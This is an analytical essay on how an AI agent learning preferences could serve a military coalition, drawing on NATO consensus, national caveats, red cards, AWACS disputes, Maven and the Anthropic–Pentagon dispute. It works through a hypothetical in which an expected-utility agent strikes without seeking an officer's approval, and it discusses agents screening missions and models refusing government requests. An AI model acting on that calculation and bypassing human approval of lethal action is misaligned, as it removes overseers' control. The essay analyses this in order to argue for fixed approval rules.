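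NATO decides by consensus, which means that a decision stands unless a government explicitly objects. The Congressional Research Service (2003) gives the example of Kosovo. Every ally knew that Greece was deeply uncomfortable about going to war with Serbia, but Greece didn't object because it knew that the others wanted to act. The allies can also use a "silence procedure", which lets a reluctant government avoid a face-to-face confrontation.

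An agent that learns preferences can learn little from silence. Suppose an operation is worth −0.3 to coalition member B, but B would lose 0.5 in goodwill by openly blocking it. B stays silent, and so does an ally to whom the operation is worth 1. An agent that reads silence as approval concludes that both approve. If the operation goes badly and B's loss grows to 0.6, B will object, and the agent will have had no warning.

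The pressure against objecting also makes the rule workable. The vetoes considered earlier came with no such pressure, which is why they led so easily to stalemate. NATO doesn't usually tell the public who broke the silence, but the other governments generally know. An agent that collected objections anonymously would remove that pressure and would probably receive more objections.

### Caveats and red cards

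An ally that lets an operation go ahead doesn't have to take part. In *NATO at War*, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) explain that reluctant members can opt out, contribute only what they choose, or impose national caveats, which limit how a commander may use their troops.

Many countries in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan placed caveats on the use of their troops. In November 2006, the force had 32,000 troops in 37 national contingents. Reuters (2006) reported that Germany, Italy, Spain and others had declined to move troops from calm areas to the violent south. Germany said that the parliamentary mandate for its 2,900 troops required them to stay in the north, apart from one-off trips. Auerswald and Saideman write that caveats, together with limits on troop numbers and shortages of equipment, gave the insurgents breathing room. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald add that caveats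 caused resentment within the coalition.

Other limits applied to the whole force. A planning document in the Danish parliament's papers, for example, ruled out counter-terrorism operations by the force or under its command.

Coalition headquarters often include national officers who can refuse a particular mission on their state's behalf, a power called a red card. The term can also cover standing refusals. The German broadcaster DW used it for the right of Germany, France, Spain and Italy to keep their troops out of the most dangerous parts of Afghanistan.

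A veto stops a mission for everyone, whereas a caveat or a red card removes only one state's forces. When ten owners each had a 10% chance of pressing a shutdown button, only 35% of voyages were completed without a stop. If ten contingents refuse missions at the same rate, but a mission needs only eight of them, 93% of missions go ahead. However, the contingents without caveats do more of the dangerous work.

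An agent should read caveats from the mandate and treat them as fixed rules, because a learner that treats a caveat as a preference may trade it away. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agent that saw German troops deploy to the north 95 times and to the south five times would infer that Germany values the north about 2.9 units more. If a southern mission were worth 4 units more to the other allies, an agent that added up utilities would send the Germans south. But the five southern trips were exceptions that the mandate allowed, so they are not evidence of what Germany would accept in exchange for a sixth.

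Red cards also rely on officers having time to use them. An officer who needs two minutes to check a mission can check 30 an hour. If an agent proposes 300 an hour, it must either wait or issue 270 of them unchecked. It could screen proposals against each state's written caveats and send the officer only the doubtful ones, but then a state's protection would depend on how well the agent interprets that state's rules.

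### One fleet, many owners

Most coalition forces still belong to individual states, which can withdraw them. NATO's AWACS aircraft, radar planes that watch the sky and direct other aircraft, are closer to the shared vessel. NATO itself owns them, bases them in Germany and flies them with multinational crews. Two disputes show what happened when member states disagreed.

On 10 February 2003, with war likely in neighbouring Iraq, Turkey asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which covers threats to an ally's security. Most allies wanted to start planning Turkey's defence. Belgium, France and Germany objected that early moves might influence the UN's debate on Iraq. The US broadcaster VOA described a rift between those three and the 16 other allies.

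After six days, NATO's secretary general concluded that the main council could make no more progress. The allies took the question to the Defence Planning Committee, which didn't include France because it had left NATO's integrated military structure. The committee reached an agreement (NATO, *Decision Sheet of the Defence Planning Committee*, 2003) and on 19 February approved plans to send AWACS aircraft and other defences (NATO, 2003).

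The dispute was therefore a short stalemate that ended in a workaround. Moving the decision to a different committee removed only France's veto. Belgium and Germany could still have blocked the plans but chose not to. The equivalent for a shared agent would be to exclude one principal from a single decision. That looks like capture, although France had chosen to leave the military structure decades earlier. The same route no longer exists, because France rejoined the structure in 2009 and NATO abolished the committee in 2010.

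The second dispute came in March 2011, when NATO joined the campaign in Libya. Germany had abstained in the UN vote that authorised the campaign. SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011) reported that Germany was withdrawing 60 to 70 soldiers from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean and taking four ships back under its own command. About a third of AWACS personnel were German, according to Pakistan Today's *Germany plans Afghan-Mediterranean AWACS shuffle*. The defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, explained that flights supporting strikes would need parliament's approval, which the government didn't want to seek.

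On 25 March, the German parliament voted by 407 to 113 to send 300 soldiers to crew AWACS aircraft over Afghanistan. Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011) called this a compromise of sorts, because it freed other NATO crews for Libya. De Maizière denied it was a direct exchange, but DW's *German AWACS answer* quotes him calling the offer a "genuine relief for NATO".

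The Libyan mission continued without the Germans. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) states that AWACS crews directed all the alliance's aircraft over Libya, in a campaign that flew more than 26,500 missions, over 9,700 of them strikes. Germany withdrew, with a workaround that limited the damage. It kept its soldiers out of a war it opposed, but in practice helped its allies fight it.

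Withdrawing crews worked because other crews could replace them. A state that leaves a shared agent has no crew to withdraw. If the agent had learned from German officers how to direct aircraft, it would use those skills over Libya whether or not Germany took part. With a separate reward model for each state, the agent could drop Germany's goals but would keep the skills it had learned from German officers. States that might want to opt out of some missions would have to settle in advance how the agent may use the training data they provide.

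### AI in NATO's headquarters

On 25 March 2025, NATO finalised its purchase of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled warfighting system from the American company Palantir, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA. American commands already used Maven heavily to share and analyse planning data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). By August, NATO had deployed its version across Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

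Public descriptions present Maven as a tool that helps staff make decisions. None appears to describe it as learning what each ally wants, or to explain what it should do when allies' rules differ. A NATO vice-admiral told the defence publisher Janes that the alliance was only "at the foothills" of understanding what the system could do, and that AI should support decisions under clear constraints. For now, allies presumably still settle their disagreements through national officers and the consensus rule.

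NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, leave the same gap. They call for lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Governability includes being able to switch a system off, but the principles don't specify which allies may do so. Lawfulness covers both national and international law, and allies can have different legal obligations. Most have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, for example, but the United States has not. An agent that planned a strike with these weapons would follow one ally's law and break another's.

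NATO allies disagree about which software to use as well as what to do with it, and some worry about a principal outside their own ranks. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports Palantir's assurance that neither the company nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven. The German armed forces have still decided to do without the software, which is understandable because software without a remote switch still needs updates and repairs. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that European defence ministries are looking for ways to depend less on Palantir. Some officials concede in *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* (The Jerusalem Post) that Europe has no exact equivalent. Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026, according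 to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

### When the developer sets limits

The company that builds an agent can come into conflict with the state that uses it. The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. Much of the evidence is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

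US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

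The two sides exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

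The distinction between caveats and red cards helps explain the quarrel. Anthropic's two prohibitions resembled caveats because they were fixed in advance and covered whole categories of use. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had also asked for something like a red card, under which the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Which of these a developer asks for matters a great deal, because a commander can plan around a fixed limit much more easily than around a phone call.

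How a developer enforces its limits also matters. According to the court, the terms for military users were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. But developers also train models to refuse some requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a US public health agency until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A state can break a contract and argue about it later, but it doesn't have that option when the refusal is part of the model.

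Hegseth's ultimatum is a real example of a threat that moves the disagreement point. If the talks had failed without the threat, the Pentagon would have bought from another company and Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth up to $200 million. The threat made failure far worse for Anthropic. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers but that the wider penalties were unlawful, partly because they punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

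On 25 September, a second court reached a different result under another law when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

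The dispute ended with the Pentagon moving its classified AI work to other models, a move it was about to finish by September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Better preference learning would hardly have helped, because each side had told the other exactly what it wanted and they disagreed about who had the final say.

A coalition would find "all lawful uses" even harder to apply, because it would have to decide whose law counts. The agent could do whatever is lawful for at least one ally, which would involve the others in acts they have banned. Or it could do only what is lawful for all of them, which would give the ally with the strictest laws a veto. Caveats suggest a middle course, in which the agent checks each part of a mission against the law of the state whose forces carry it out, but that is impossible for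 the parts the agent carries out itself.

### Allies and enemies

The parties to all these conflicts wanted many of the same things. In 2003, the allies argued about when to start planning Turkey's defence, but none of them wanted Iraq to attack Turkey. In terms of the vessel, *c* was well above 0.5. In 2011, Germany thought the Libyan campaign was a mistake, but still cared enough about the alliance to send crews to Afghanistan.

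NATO's experience is weak evidence about whether a preference-learning agent could serve states at war with each other, because enemies, unlike allies, may count each other's losses as gains. There appears to be no public case of such an agent serving states hostile to each other.

The closest precedents involve people, rather than AI, doing a narrow task. In July 2022, five months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both countries agreed to let ships carry Ukrainian grain across the Black Sea. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials staffed a joint centre in Istanbul and inspected the ships. The arrangement lasted about a year, until Russia pulled out. Russia and Ukraine agreed on almost nothing else, but they shared an institution for as long as both preferred it to having none.

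### Secrets a coalition has to keep

A shared agent needs information about what each state will and won't do. That information would also be valuable to an enemy, because a full list of caveats shows where a coalition won't fight.

Even an agent that never leaks the list may reveal it through its choices. Suppose unrestricted contingents go south half the time, and B's troops have a secret caveat that keeps them in the north. If an enemy sees B's troops go north ten times in a row, it can be fairly sure they have a caveat, since an unrestricted contingent would do this by chance only about one time in a thousand. The agent could hide the pattern by also keeping some unrestricted contingents in the north, but the south would then have fewer troops.

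Secrecy also makes it easier for a state that wants to avoid danger to claim a caveat it doesn't have, because the agent can't check a secret rule. A public mandate like Germany's is better evidence of a real restriction, because a government can't easily invent a vote in parliament. But a government might ask parliament for a narrow mandate so that it has an excuse later.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

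An agent usually learns by acting and seeing how people respond. With lethal force, the response comes too late to prevent the harm. If an agent had planned the strike missions over Libya and, in 1% of cases, misjudged what its principals allowed, it would have sent out about 97 missions they didn't allow.

Asking first helps, but an agent that maximises expected utility won't always ask. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the allies permit a strike. A permitted strike is worth 1 and a forbidden one is worth −50, so striking at once is worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 on average. If waiting for an officer's approval loses 20% of the strike's value, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, so the agent waits. If waiting loses 60% of the value, it is worth only about 0.40, so the agent strikes without asking.

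This calculation depends on the −50, which the agent must estimate and which the allies may see very differently. If the agent estimated it at −10, it would strike without asking whenever waiting lost more than about a tenth of the value. Allies that want an officer to approve every strike should therefore make approval a fixed rule instead of leaving it to the agent's calculation.

### Laws that no deal can waive

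So far, the agent has considered only its principals' wishes and whether a treaty forbids the mission. In war, the law also protects people who aren't principals. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, and two governments can't make such an attack lawful by agreeing to it. The Geneva Conventions bar states from agreeing to reduce protections for prisoners, the wounded and civilians.

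An agent may therefore have to refuse a mission that every principal wants, which breaks Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Excluding malice also broke that condition, but it required the agent to judge a bloc's motives. The agent doesn't need to judge motives here, because an attack aimed at civilians is illegal whether it is motivated by spite or fear.

The agent should remove unlawful missions before it scales the blocs' utilities. Otherwise an unlawful blockade could change the agent's choice without being a real option, as the naval drill did earlier.

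An attack on a military target is also unlawful if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Somebody has to judge each attack using facts that may change by the hour, so a list of forbidden missions can't cover this rule. The agent can't make that judgement using the blocs' priority weights, because a political benefit to A or B doesn't count as a military advantage.

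Taking turns doesn't fully separate the states' legal responsibilities either. A state that knowingly helps another break international law can be responsible for that help. If the agent carries out an unlawful strike during A's turn, using B's data and B's share of the computers, B may be responsible too. B therefore has a legal reason to keep the power to stop the agent during A's turn, even though A could suspect B of using that power for other purposes.
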